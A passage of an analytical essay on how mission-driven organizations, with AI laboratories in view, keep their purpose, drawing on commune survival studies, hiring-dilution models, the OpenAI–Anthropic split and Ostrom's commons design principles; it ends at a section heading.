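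Students in the groups that chose more than the minimum loss gave away an average of 3.8 to 4.9 tokens, depending on the round, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 in the other groups. Only about one free rider in six chose a group with extra losses, while between 42% and 59% of the other students did. Average earnings were slightly higher in the groups with extra losses, even after the losses, although some members did worse than they would have elsewhere.

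So the mechanism can work without any shared belief, at least for a couple of hours and with small sums of money. Outside the laboratory, the evidence for secular groups is much weaker. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) compared 11 such groups, including four demanding American college fraternities, and found that the costs of membership did not explain trust.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offered a possible explanation for the difference. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest does not disprove the promise. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, and can see whether they are getting one. They are likely to judge a demanding rule by its visible results too, and to resent it if they can't see any.

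### Other explanations for the same pattern

Strict communes may have lasted longer for reasons that have little to do with their rules. For example, unusually committed founders may both write strict rules and work hard to keep a commune alive. In that case the rules are a sign of commitment, and a less committed group that copied them would gain little.

Ruffle and Sosis studied cooperation on Israeli kibbutzim, farming communes that traditionally shared all income equally. They had pairs of members from the same kibbutz anonymously play a game about a shared pot of money. Each player decided how much to take, and whatever they left in the pot grew before the two divided it. If they asked for more than the pot held between them, both got nothing. Religious men who went to synagogue every day were the most cooperative group. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than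 religious women, who have fewer duties of public worship. This fits the idea that shared ritual builds cooperation, but men who are already cooperative may also be more likely to attend every day.

Shared belief and background may also explain why some communes lasted. When the sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data in 1988, he found that a common ethnic background and a common faith were both associated with stronger commitment. Many of the longest-lived communes consisted of German-speaking immigrants, who would have found it hard to leave because they barely spoke English.

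Long life may also have produced the rules. A commune that lasts 60 years has more time to adopt a ban on alcohol than one that lasts two, and it leaves more records in which a historian can find the ban. Kanter's method made this problem worse. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson noted that she counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time (summarized in Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019, *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*).

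Finally, some communes were richer or larger than others. Bader and colleagues tested whether such differences affected survival, using 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory, of which 85 had disbanded by 2000. Among religious communes, 86% survived, compared with 78% of the rest. The researchers then ran a regression on the 233 communes with complete data to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, and those that owned their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving of those that didn't. Religion, joining fees and income sharing had no statistically significant effect.

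The study's data are too weak to support its conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival. The regression gives religious communes about 1.5 times the odds of surviving, and communes with a joining fee about twice the odds, but a sample of 233 is too small to tell whether those differences arose by chance. The study also leaves out 96 communes that could not be traced, many of which had probably folded. And a commune had to survive long enough to get into the directory, so the study misses many early failures.

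Thies examined 281 American communes started between 1683 and 1937 and found that an index of costly demands predicted success, but so did letting members keep some private property. The two results are compatible because equal sharing tempts people to free-ride. The Harmony Society, a celibate German sect that came to Pennsylvania in 1805, lasted about a century. It held its property in common but let each household keep a garden.

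### Who joined the Shakers and who left the kibbutz

The Shakers demanded about as much as any American group. Members gave up sex, private property and wages, and confessed their sins to elders. The group grew from 1,373 members in 1800 to 3,842 in 1850, then declined until only a few remained in one village in Maine. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2022) describes how the economist John Murray used Shaker records to find out who joined.

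The Shakers rarely turned anyone away and relied on the hardness of their life to screen members, which worked less and less well. At New Lebanon, in New York, Murray found that membership rose whenever the wider economy slumped, and that men who joined during a slump were less likely to stay. In two other villages, he measured literacy by checking whether members could sign their names to Shaker documents. Early members were mostly literate, but later recruits were less literate than both the established members and the people living nearby.

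How much an applicant sacrifices by meeting a commune's requirements depends on their alternatives. Someone with no property loses nothing by agreeing to give it up, and a promise of food and shelter is attractive to someone who has just lost a job. Murray thought the decline in recruits may have been the main reason the Shakers shrank. Celibacy probably contributed too. Children whom members brought with them or took in also left sooner than adult converts, who had chosen the life.

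The most capable members of a kibbutz had the best reasons to leave. An eye surgeon who worked in Tel Aviv took home the same income as a dishwasher in the kibbutz dining hall. Abramitzky (2008) found in *The Limits of Equality* that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. Kibbutzim slowed these departures by owning everything jointly. Members who left could not take a house or, as Abramitzky noted in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, their share of the swimming pool.

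He could test how much this mattered because a financial crisis in the 1980s cost some kibbutzim far more than others. The ones that stayed wealthy lost fewer members and kept more of their equality. But the kibbutzim that had borrowed most were hit hardest, and they may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. His figures on departures also cover only 1983 to 1995, so *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz* advises caution in applying them to longer periods.

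After the crisis, many kibbutzim gave up equal sharing in stages. Households began to pay for their own electricity and travel, some dining halls stopped serving dinner, and eventually members received different wages for different work. According to the Cato Institute, the effective tax on an extra shekel earned fell from 100% to between 20% and 50%.

According to *Attitudes Towards Free Markets and Socialism* (2021), a preliminary paper based on 25 years of annual surveys, the reform also made members more supportive of unequal wages and less supportive of joint ownership. An organization that changes a founding rule to keep its best people may therefore find a few years later that hardly anyone wants the old rule back.

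### Whether lasting is succeeding

Nearly all of this research measures survival rather than whether communes kept their purpose. Oneida, a commune in New York State whose members practised group marriage, lasted 33 years, easily long enough to pass Kanter's test. In 1881 its members turned it into a joint-stock company, which became known for cutlery. The Shakers, by contrast, have kept their practice of celibacy but nearly died out.

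It is harder to say whether the kibbutzim kept their original purpose. Their members openly debated and voted on the new pay rules. If the founders' purpose was a thriving Jewish farming community, different wages were a new means to it, but if their purpose was equality, most kibbutzim have replaced that purpose and survived.

The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) discusses whether a commune that closed after a few years necessarily failed. A commune formed to demonstrate a way of building or farming may have closed because it had achieved that purpose.

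Rubin and colleagues proposed using members' satisfaction instead of longevity as the measure of a community's success. They surveyed more than 1,400 existing communities and got 215 usable replies, mostly from one person per community. Eleven possible membership requirements, such as vows, contracts and abstentions, had no relation to satisfaction. Communities in which members had equal power over decisions scored 0.9 points higher on a ten-point satisfaction scale.

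This measure also has problems. Its 13 questions were all about how the community made decisions, so it is unsurprising that the decision-making method predicted the answers. And members can be very happy in an organization that has drifted from its original purpose.

### Costs that a research organization could set

Unlike a commune, a research organization pays its staff and can dismiss the lazy ones. But its managers can't easily observe whether a researcher would report a result that loses the organization a contract. Requiring a sacrifice is useful if it helps reveal this. The sacrifice should be greater for people who don't care about the purpose than for those who do, and they should make it when they join.

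| Requirement | Who finds it most expensive | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay below the market rate | People with better offers, or with debts | Screens for commitment until the job becomes prestigious |
| Giving away shares on joining | People who came to get rich | Screens, if what they keep is modest |
| Limits on publishing | People who want an academic career | Screens at first, traps later |
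| Losing earned shares on leaving | People who have come to disagree | Traps |
| Professing the founders' opinions | Honest doubters | Produces conformity |

Low pay is the simplest case. Suppose a laboratory pays $200,000 for work that would earn $300,000 elsewhere. A researcher who would give up $120,000 a year to work on the problem accepts, and one who would give up nothing declines. Then the laboratory becomes famous, and two years there add $250,000 to a person's later earnings, or $125,000 for each year served. That exceeds the $100,000 pay cut, so the second researcher now applies too. The same pay cut no longer screens out people who would sacrifice nothing for the work, much as Shaker austerity stopped screening out the uncommitted in a recession.

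Low pay also keeps out committed people who have children or student loans, but barely affects someone with family money. Since the best researchers usually have the best offers, a single low salary for everyone encourages the kind of departures that Abramitzky found. Thies's result on private property suggests that a moderate pay cut that leaves people enough to live on comfortably would lose little.

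An organization that pays in shares could ask new staff to sign half of their shares over to a charity, irrevocably, before anyone knows what the shares will be worth. This leaves salaries alone, so it is easier on people with debts, but half of a very large grant may still be more than any other employer would offer. The timing of the commitment also matters. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which will be an enormous sacrifice if they carry it out. But they made that promise publicly after the company had become valuable, so it could not have screened anyone when they founded it.

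Limits on publishing can at first screen out less committed recruits but later make it hard for researchers to leave. When MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private, anyone who joined had to give up much of the credit that academic careers depend on. That probably discouraged people who mainly wanted a reputation. But after five years under such a policy, a researcher has little to show another employer, and outsiders can't tell whether the secret work is good. An organization that needs secrecy can reduce the harm by setting a date when each result becomes public unless someone argues for a longer delay, and by letting trusted outsiders read private work so they can write references.

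Penalties for leaving do the most damage because they keep the people who no longer believe in the organization's work. OpenAI's former exit agreements, which put departing employees' earned shares at risk if they criticized the company, are an extreme example. Retention figures look excellent under such terms, but staff who can't afford to resign can't credibly threaten to, so managers have less reason to listen to them.

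Some of Kanter's mechanisms would also work badly on researchers. Renunciation would cut them off from outside colleagues who might spot their mistakes. Sessions of mutual criticism could teach them to keep bad news to themselves. Asking applicants to agree with the founders about how dangerous AI is would be a harmful screen, because it would exclude honest doubters and admit people who only pretend to agree.

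Not everyone who works for an organization needs to make the same sacrifice. The Shakers hired many outside workers, and Murray was surprised to find that communities with more hired workers were less likely to dissolve. A laboratory can reasonably hire an accountant at the market rate and ask for a sacrifice only from people who will decide what it studies, publishes and sells.

A board can check whether any of this works in its own organization. When each researcher is hired, someone can record the best competing offer that person turned down. Three years later, the board can check its log of decisions in which purpose and income conflicted to see who argued for the purpose. If the people who gave up the most money were no more likely than the rest to argue for the purpose, the low pay is only saving money.

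## Selecting and training new members during growth

Demanding entry requirements affect people when they join, but an organization's values ten years later also depend on how many people it has hired since, what they learned after arriving, and which of them left.

### How hiring dilutes a purpose

Call an employee a holder if they would put the purpose first when it conflicted with income or with their own career. Let *a* be the share of holders among current staff and *h* the share among new hires. Each year a fraction *q* of the staff leave and the total grows by a fraction *g*. If holders are as likely to leave as anyone else, next year's share is

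*a*′ = [(1 − *q*)*a* + (*g* + *q*)*h*] / (1 + *g*)

The first term is the number of holders who stay, and the second is the number of holders among the hires. The hires include replacements for people who leave as well as people filling new posts.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 staff, 90 of whom share its original purpose. Each year 10% of staff leave, and 40% of hires share the purpose. If the laboratory doubles in size in a year, nine of the 90 leave, along with one other person, and 44 of the 110 hires share the purpose. That makes 125 of 200 staff, or 62.5%, down from 90%.

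| Year | No growth | 10% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 81% | 63% |
| 3 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| 5 | 70% | 58% | 41% |
| 9 | 59% | 48% | 40% |
| 16 | 49% | 42% | 40% |

Members who hold the original purpose become a minority in year 3 if the laboratory doubles in size every year, in year 9 if it grows by 10% a year, and in year 16 if it doesn't grow at all.

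In every case the share falls towards 40%, the share among hires. Subtracting *h* from both sides of the formula shows why:

*a*′ − *h* = (*a* − *h*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *g*)

Each year the gap between the staff and the hires shrinks to 45% of its former size if the laboratory doubles, and to 82% if it grows by 10%. The share's final level depends only on *h*, so a board that slows hiring only delays the change unless it uses the extra time to choose or train people better.

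Selecting more carefully requires more applicants. Suppose that 20 of every 100 applicants are holders, and that interviewers accept 80% of the holders and 30% of the rest. They hire 16 holders and 24 others, so *h* is 0.4. To raise *h* to 0.6, they would have to accept only 13% of the others. They would then hire about 27 of every 100 applicants instead of 40, so they would need 50% more applicants to fill the same posts. A manager who has to fill those posts quickly will be tempted to relax the standard instead, so fast growth may also lower *h*.

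### Training and departures

Training can turn recruits into holders of the original purpose after they arrive. If a course persuades 30% of the recruits who weren't holders, the share of recruits who are holders, *h*, in effect rises from 0.4 to 0.58, and holders keep their majority permanently. But recruits also learn from the colleagues they work with. If only a holder can persuade a recruit, and managers assign mentors at random, training becomes less effective as holders become scarcer.

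Departures matter too. All the rows below assume 10% growth, and in the last two, one group loses 15% of its members each year and the other loses 5%.

| | Holders in the long run | First year in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| No training, equal departures | 40% | 9 |
| A course persuades 30% of other recruits | 58% | Never |
| Random mentors, of whom only holders persuade | 49% | 22 |
| Holders leave three times as often | 29% | 5 |
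| Others leave three times as often | 53% | Never |

Selective exit can push holders' share of the staff well below their share of hires, and it can be hard to notice. In the fourth row, the laboratory's total turnover falls from 14% to about 8% as the holders disappear, which its managers might well report as an improvement in morale.

The organization theorists Harrison and Carroll combined hiring, training and turnover in a 1991 computer simulation. Each simulated employee had a score for how fully they had adopted the values that managers wanted. Managers and colleagues could change that score, newcomers changed more easily than veterans, and people who fitted badly were more likely to leave. The simulated cultures usually became stable, despite heavy turnover. Rapid growth and high turnover sometimes even helped to stabilize them, because the people who left often fitted badly and their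 replacements were easier to teach.

The simpler model can produce a similar effect. Suppose a laboratory has drifted until only 30% of its staff are holders, and then introduces the training course. Holders regain a majority in year 7 if the staff grows 10% a year, and in year 2 if it doubles every year.

Cultural stability also depends on who influences whom. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison simulated an organization in which all members influence one another, and the strength of that influence changes with how similar two members are. When influence followed cohorts (groups of people who joined at about the same time), the culture stayed stable as turnover rose.

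In these simulations, managers always want the right values and keep teaching them. If an organization's managers have drifted from its original purpose, effective training spreads their changed values to new members faster.

### Two Bolivian banks

In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two lenders with opposite hiring policies. Banco Solidario (BancoSol) grew out of a Bolivian nonprofit that could not keep up with demand for small loans, and became a regulated bank in 1992. Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes opened in 1995. Both needed loan officers who cared about poor borrowers and would also collect repayments.

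BancoSol hired experienced people from social work and from banking. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, planned on "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal* (Battilana, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups came to resent each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate. Los Andes hired graduates with almost no work experience and taught them the job. It grew more slowly at first, but its approach lasted better, and BancoSol later moved towards it.

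In training, BancoSol's managers stressed the mission, while those at Los Andes stressed doing the work well, which people with different motives could agree on. Los Andes also tied loan officers' pay to both the number and the quality of their loans. Training like that at Los Andes carries the danger Merton described, because staff who learn to admire good procedure may stop asking what it is for.

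This comparison covers only two banks, and Los Andes could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. BancoSol's average loan grew after it became a bank, but it still lent mainly small sums to very small businesses, so its conflict was not a case of mission drift. Battilana and Dorado concluded that hiring and training can reduce the tension between social and financial aims only to a point. Hiring and training also can't protect a bank from its owners. In 2016 the German group that had come to own Los Andes sold it to a conventional Bolivian bank, which absorbed it, while BancoSol is still operating.

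In *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, Pinz (2024) studied seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian nonprofit lenders and proposed that they remain stable when their culture reconciles their competing aims.

A research institute can rarely copy Los Andes, because it needs people who already know a great deal. French companies that employ and retrain the long-term unemployed may be a better model. They need social workers to help trainees with housing, health and job applications, and supervisors to get goods made and delivered, and the two groups compete for the trainees' time. Battilana (2018) reports in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* that the companies that did well both socially and financially kept the two jobs separate and held meetings in which social workers and supervisors argued over each trade-off until they agreed.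 A laboratory could do this with researchers and sales staff, as long as the sales staff can't just wait for the researchers to give in.

Organizations can also look for people who already care about both aims. Battilana describes an American natural-foods chain where managers like this calmed disputes between idealistic and commercially minded shop workers. The chain favoured them for promotion.

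### What happened when start-ups changed their model

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began following young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994, and tracked 167 of them according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*. *The Road Taken*, an early report by Baron, Burton and Hannan on 100 of these firms, showed that founders had started with a blueprint for how to employ people. The blueprints differed in what would tie employees to the firm, how managers would control the work, and what to look for in recruits.

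The researchers sorted the firms into five types. "Commitment" firms hired people who would fit in and relied on loyalty and shared values to guide them. "Star" firms hired the most talented people they could find and left them alone. The other three relied on technical teamwork, formal rules, or close supervision by the boss.

Hsu, Baron and colleagues reported in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that, over about a decade, firms that changed their founder's blueprint were three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing the blueprint disrupts a firm more than replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider, because the blueprint is more closely tied to the firm's identity.

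Changing a firm's blueprint does damage partly through staff turnover. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that such changes made more employees leave, which then hurt the firm's performance. The longest-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to go. In a mission-driven organization, those are the people who learned the purpose from its founders, so a new pay scheme or management structure could drive out more of them than of newer staff, even if nobody meant to change the purpose.

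But some of these firms may have changed their blueprint because they were already failing. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often made such changes to cut costs, and that investors sometimes pushed for them when money was short. So the "three times" figure probably overstates the harm done by the change itself. The study also measured survival and financial success, and a company can keep its founder's way of employing people while abandoning the founder's purpose.

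Hannan also pointed out that rules and close control work better in large firms, but that moving to them from a commitment or star model is dangerous. A founder who expects to employ 500 people might therefore introduce some formal rules when there are 20, so that early staff know what they are joining.

### Who votes on new members

If members vote on who may join, and newcomers then get a vote, each admission can change later ones. Suppose a council of five decides everything by majority, and three members put the purpose first while two want more commercial work. All five would like to admit a brilliant chemist, but she would side with the commercial members, and the purpose-first members could no longer get anything passed. So they turn her down. They could instead first admit a mediocre researcher whom nobody much wants but who shares their view. That would give them four votes to two,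 and they would still have a majority of four to three after admitting the chemist.

Barbera, Maschler and Shalev (1998) analysed this kind of reasoning in a society that elects members over several rounds. In their model, one existing member's support is enough to admit a candidate. But a member may delay electing a friend who would then admit people the member does not want, and may sometimes gain by voting for an enemy.

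In *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), the economist Kevin Roberts studied clubs whose voters decide by majority vote who can vote in the future, such as trade unions, workers' cooperatives and the European Union. Voters in such a club have to consider what later members will vote for. Suppose a club has ten members who would all prefer a club of twenty, but they expect that a majority of the twenty would want forty, and a majority of the forty would want eighty. If the original ten dislike a club of eighty more than a club of ten, they may refuse to grow at all. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that any later expansion needs three-quarters of the votes, provided that a simple majority can't repeal the rule.

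Outsiders sometimes join an organization to take it over. In 2004, groups seeking lower immigration tried to get the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization, to campaign for it by backing candidates for the club's board and urging sympathizers to join and vote. The club's leaders publicized the attempt, and members turned out in unusually large numbers to defeat the candidates by a wide margin. The attempt could easily have succeeded in a smaller organization whose members rarely vote.

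A waiting period helps against a sudden takeover but not against slow dilution. Suppose the laboratory that doubles every year makes staff work for two years before they can vote. The share of holders among voters then equals their share of the whole staff two years earlier, so holders lose their majority among voters in year 5 instead of year 3. Only a fifth of the staff can vote, and the rest may reasonably resent it. A test of what applicants understand, like the one the volunteer software project Debian uses, helps more because it can raise *h* itself.

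Few research organizations give their staff a vote, but the same reasoning applies to any board whose members choose their own successors.

### The founding of Anthropic

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving along with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic the next year. The group included Daniela Amodei, who had been vice president of safety and policy, the policy director Jack Clark, and Tom Brown, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model. In 2019, OpenAI had created its profit-making arm, partly to offer staff equity. The timing fits the pattern that Baron and Hannan's group found, in which long-serving staff leave after a change in the organizational model, though one case can't confirm it.

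On one reading, the departure preserved OpenAI's original purpose by moving it somewhere safer. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree should pursue their own with colleagues they trust. At Anthropic, the founders could write a safety policy and choose the company's legal form without first persuading OpenAI's leaders. They also gave safety researchers who were unhappy at OpenAI another place to work.

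On the other reading, the departure weakened the purpose at OpenAI, which kept its computers, its partnership with Microsoft and most of its staff. The number of people who left would not have made much difference by itself. If 60 of 100 employees are holders and 12 of them leave together, hiring 12 replacements with an *h* of 0.4 still leaves about 53 holders. But senior people choose new hires and so affect *h*, which determines the long-run share of holders. Senior people can also object with authority. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the people who had left for Anthropic were not there to argue against it.

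OpenAI replaced some of what it had lost when it hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to work on alignment. He later led that research until 2024, when he too resigned and joined Anthropic. His case supports both readings, since OpenAI could still attract such people but did not keep him.

The two readings are compatible, and how much OpenAI lost depends on whether Anthropic's founders could still have won arguments there. If they could not, OpenAI lost little when they left. Amodei's account suggests that they thought they could not, but people who resign have a reason to remember it that way. It is also unclear whether the split helped the purpose overall, because Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors. If the purpose includes careful development, a race between the two laboratories can harm it, even if both were founded to serve it.

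### Keeping disagreement

An organization that hires only people who agree with it can be wrong for years without finding out. Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, builds on a simulation that the organization theorist James March published in 1991. In March's simulation, employees and their organization learned from each other about an outside world that neither fully understood. When employees adopted the organization's beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed and stopped learning, even though some of their beliefs were still false. Slower learning gave better results in the long run. When employees learned fast, a moderate flow of newcomers helped because they brought different knowledge, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced.

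Agreement among members also has benefits. Carrillo and Gromb show in *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations* that old and uniform organizations are slow to adopt a new culture when circumstances change, but that this slowness encourages staff to develop skills and habits that are useful only in the existing culture. A researcher about to spend five years on an unprofitable problem will want some assurance that colleagues will still care about it at the end.

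The objection is much weaker if managers select people who agree with the purpose, whether or not they agree about the means. March's employees disagreed about facts but shared a goal. A cancer institute gains from a biologist who thinks its favourite theory is wrong, as long as the biologist cares whether patients survive.

Disagreement about an organization's means is easy to confuse with disagreement about its purpose. For example, a candidate at an AI company might share its aim of avoiding a catastrophe but think it should stop training more capable models. Stopping would end the company's business, so an interviewer could easily mistake this view for hostility to the purpose. A company that turns such people away will hear less criticism of its central assumption. If it hires them and then ignores them, they will probably leave as a group.

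Interviewers can try to separate the two by asking about a past decision in which purpose and income conflicted, preferably one without an obvious right answer. They ask the candidate for the best argument against what the organization did, then ask what the candidate would have done. They score how well the candidate criticizes the means and, separately, how much weight the candidate gives to the purpose. Applicants can fake concern for the purpose, so the scores are only a rough estimate of *h*. Someone outside management can repeat the exercise anonymously with staff after a year, and again with those who leave, to estimate the effects of training and selective exit. If the purpose score has risen after a year but the criticism score has fallen sharply, the training is teaching recruits to keep their criticisms to themselves.

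## Making and enforcing shared rules: Ostrom's design principles

Even people who care about a purpose may neglect the work of protecting it. A researcher who spends a week checking a colleague's safety claims loses a week on her own project, while everyone who relies on the laboratory's reputation benefits. Farmers who share a pasture are similarly tempted to leave the work to others, yet some villages have kept their pastures productive for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom explained what such groups had in common, work that earned her a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

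### The cows of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom relied on the anthropologist Robert Netting, who had studied its records. Families in Törbel owned their gardens, vineyards and hay meadows, but they shared the summer pasture high on the mountain. Each extra cow a family sent up gave that family more cheese and left less grass for everyone else's cows.

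In 1483 the villagers of Törbel signed articles forming an association to govern the pasture, the forest and the wasteland. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to use this shared land. A 1517 rule barred any family from sending more cows up the mountain than it could feed through the winter. Winter hay came mostly from a family's own meadows, so its private land limited its use of the shared land, and neighbours could judge roughly how much hay it had.

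The families sent all their cows up together, and the association counted them on arrival. The count also determined how much cheese each family would receive, so everyone had a reason to watch it. An official who fined an offender kept half the fine. Families worked on repairing paths and huts in proportion to the number of cows they sent, and met every year to elect officers and discuss the rules. Netting found the winter-feeding rule still in force in the twentieth century.

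Ostrom couldn't tell from one village which of these arrangements mattered, so she compared long-lived cases in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines with others that had failed or were struggling, such as fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. At first she looked for specific rules that the successful cases shared, and found none. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013) explain why in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*. If there are ten good ways to monitor a pasture, no single one will correlate strongly with success. When Ostrom grouped the rules by what they did, she found a pattern, which she summarized in eight design principles.

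### The eight principles

Most of the examples here come from a later survey of the evidence, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*.

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Without this, people who hold back are only saving the resource for strangers. In Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village that Ostrom studied, net owners took turns at the beach but couldn't stop newcomers from buying nets, so each owner's turn came round less and less often.
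2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions. People are more willing to keep a rule that is practical and fair. The Nepali municipality of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting in a forest, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, and few people complied.
3. Collective choice. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, because they know best where the rules go wrong. In Endabeg, in Tanzania, residents belonged to a village assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land, but it was too weak to decide anything.
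4. Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them. Many people will keep a rule only as long as they believe that others are keeping it. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, households paid two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no say over them, and people were starting to take too much timber.
5. Graduated sanctions. A small first offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones. This corrects people who slip without driving them out. Three communities in Maharashtra, India, had such a scale on paper. Only one applied it strictly, and only that one managed its forest well.
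6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Even honest people disagree about what a rule means, and quarrels that nobody settles get worse. At Chilika Lake in India, a conflict between traditional fishers and newcomers led in 1999 to violence in which four people were shot.
7. The right to organize. Outside authorities accept that the group may make its own rules. Otherwise a member who dislikes a rule can go over the group's head. Several aid projects in West Africa in the 1990s failed partly because their organizers ignored the institutions that villagers already had.
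8. Nested levels. When a resource is part of a larger system, each level of the system has its own rules. Farmers on one ditch can share their water fairly, but they need an agreement covering the whole river to stop people upstream from taking it.

### Testing the principles

Ostrom drew the principles from the same cases she used to illustrate them, so they needed testing on other cases. Cox and colleagues gathered 91 studies published after her book and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The 82 empirical studies scored much higher than the nine purely theoretical ones, which averaged 2.33.

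They also coded 77 individual cases. For each one, they recorded whether the group had managed its resource successfully over the long term, and whether the report gave evidence that each principle was present or absent. They split three of the principles in two. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Principle | Succeeded where present | Succeeded where absent |
|---|---|---|
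| 1. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 1. Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| 4. Monitors exist | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
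| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 7. Right to organize | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 8. Nested levels | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Groups with a given principle did better in every row. Only the gap for nested levels narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The strongest result is for monitors who answer to the users, which matters for laboratories because many of their safety checkers answer to managers.

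These figures don't give a new group's chance of success. Researchers choose which villages to write about, and most reports left out some of the principles, so each row covers a different set of cases. The coders also relied on each author's judgement, and an author who sees a healthy forest may be more inclined to call its monitoring good. Any tendency among Ostrom's admirers to look harder for her principles can't explain much of the result, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as well as the 60 that did.

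Whether good rules cause good results is harder to establish. One study of forests in the Indian Himalaya found that they were in better condition where villagers hired a guard for more months of the year. Another study, of 95 forests, found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after the forests had declined. A third factor could also produce both good rules and good results. Some critics argue that rules are easier to enforce, whatever they are, when members can hurt one another and expect to go on living together.

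The list also omits some factors, including group size and how closely the group is tied to outside markets. A study of 48 irrigation systems in southern India found less cooperation where farmers had more connections to towns and markets. Cox and colleagues accept this criticism and say the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues looked for successful combinations of the principles in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Testing the principles one at a time can't show, for example, whether monitoring works without sanctions. Clear limits on membership mattered most where the resource moved around, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stayed in place. Both parts of the second principle were important everywhere.

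Wilson and colleagues argue that the principles suit almost any group whose members must cooperate, and give examples from schools and neighbourhoods. In a classroom programme called the Good Behavior Game, young children agree on rules and then compete in teams to keep them. In the 1980s, researchers in Baltimore randomly assigned some classes to play it, and years later those pupils were less likely to have been suspended and more likely to finish high school. In Binghamton, New York, Wilson helped design a programme around the principles for teenagers who had failed at least three classes. By the end of the year, they did as well as the district's average pupil in state examinations.

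Both results are impressive, but neither isolates the effect of the principles, because the Baltimore children also won prizes and the Binghamton teenagers had a principal who dealt with them every day. Wilson and colleagues call for a systematic study of other kinds of group. They also note that close relatives, proven friends and people in an emergency can often cooperate without monitoring or sanctions. Five founders in one room may therefore do well with hardly any rules, and may not foresee that fifty employees will need more.

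### What a laboratory can use up

To apply Ostrom's principles, a research organization has to identify which of its resources are like a pasture in being shared, hard to keep people from using, and easy to deplete.

Of the things a laboratory's teams share, credibility is most like the common-pool resources Ostrom studied. Every team that publishes under the laboratory's name relies on the trust that the laboratory's earlier reports have earned. If one team overstates a result to win attention, readers will doubt the other teams' next reports too. Managers can partly control how teams use the laboratory's credibility by reviewing publications, but they can't review every talk and interview.

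Staff time for unrewarded work, such as checking colleagues' code or training newcomers, is limited, but it becomes a commons only if no manager rations it by assigning hours. Trust among colleagues is different because honest use tends to increase it. A researcher who admits a mistake and suffers no harm will admit the next one sooner. Only abuse depletes trust, so rules should punish abuse without discouraging people from relying on one another.

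Unlike a commons, the purpose itself is what economists call a public good, because many people can serve it without leaving any less for others. The danger is that people will neglect it rather than overuse it. Cox and colleagues expect public goods to need different arrangements from commons, so Ostrom's advice on contributions and monitoring is more useful for protecting a purpose than her advice on keeping outsiders away.

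Törbel's villagers also owned the pasture they used, whereas a laboratory's capital comes from outsiders, who may want rules that the researchers would never choose. Like the irrigators with better links to town, researchers with generous job offers elsewhere are less dependent on what they share. They need their laboratory's reputation less than a farmer needs grass.

Finally, the principles can help a group to cooperate for any end at all. A price-fixing cartel could satisfy all eight.

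### Debian

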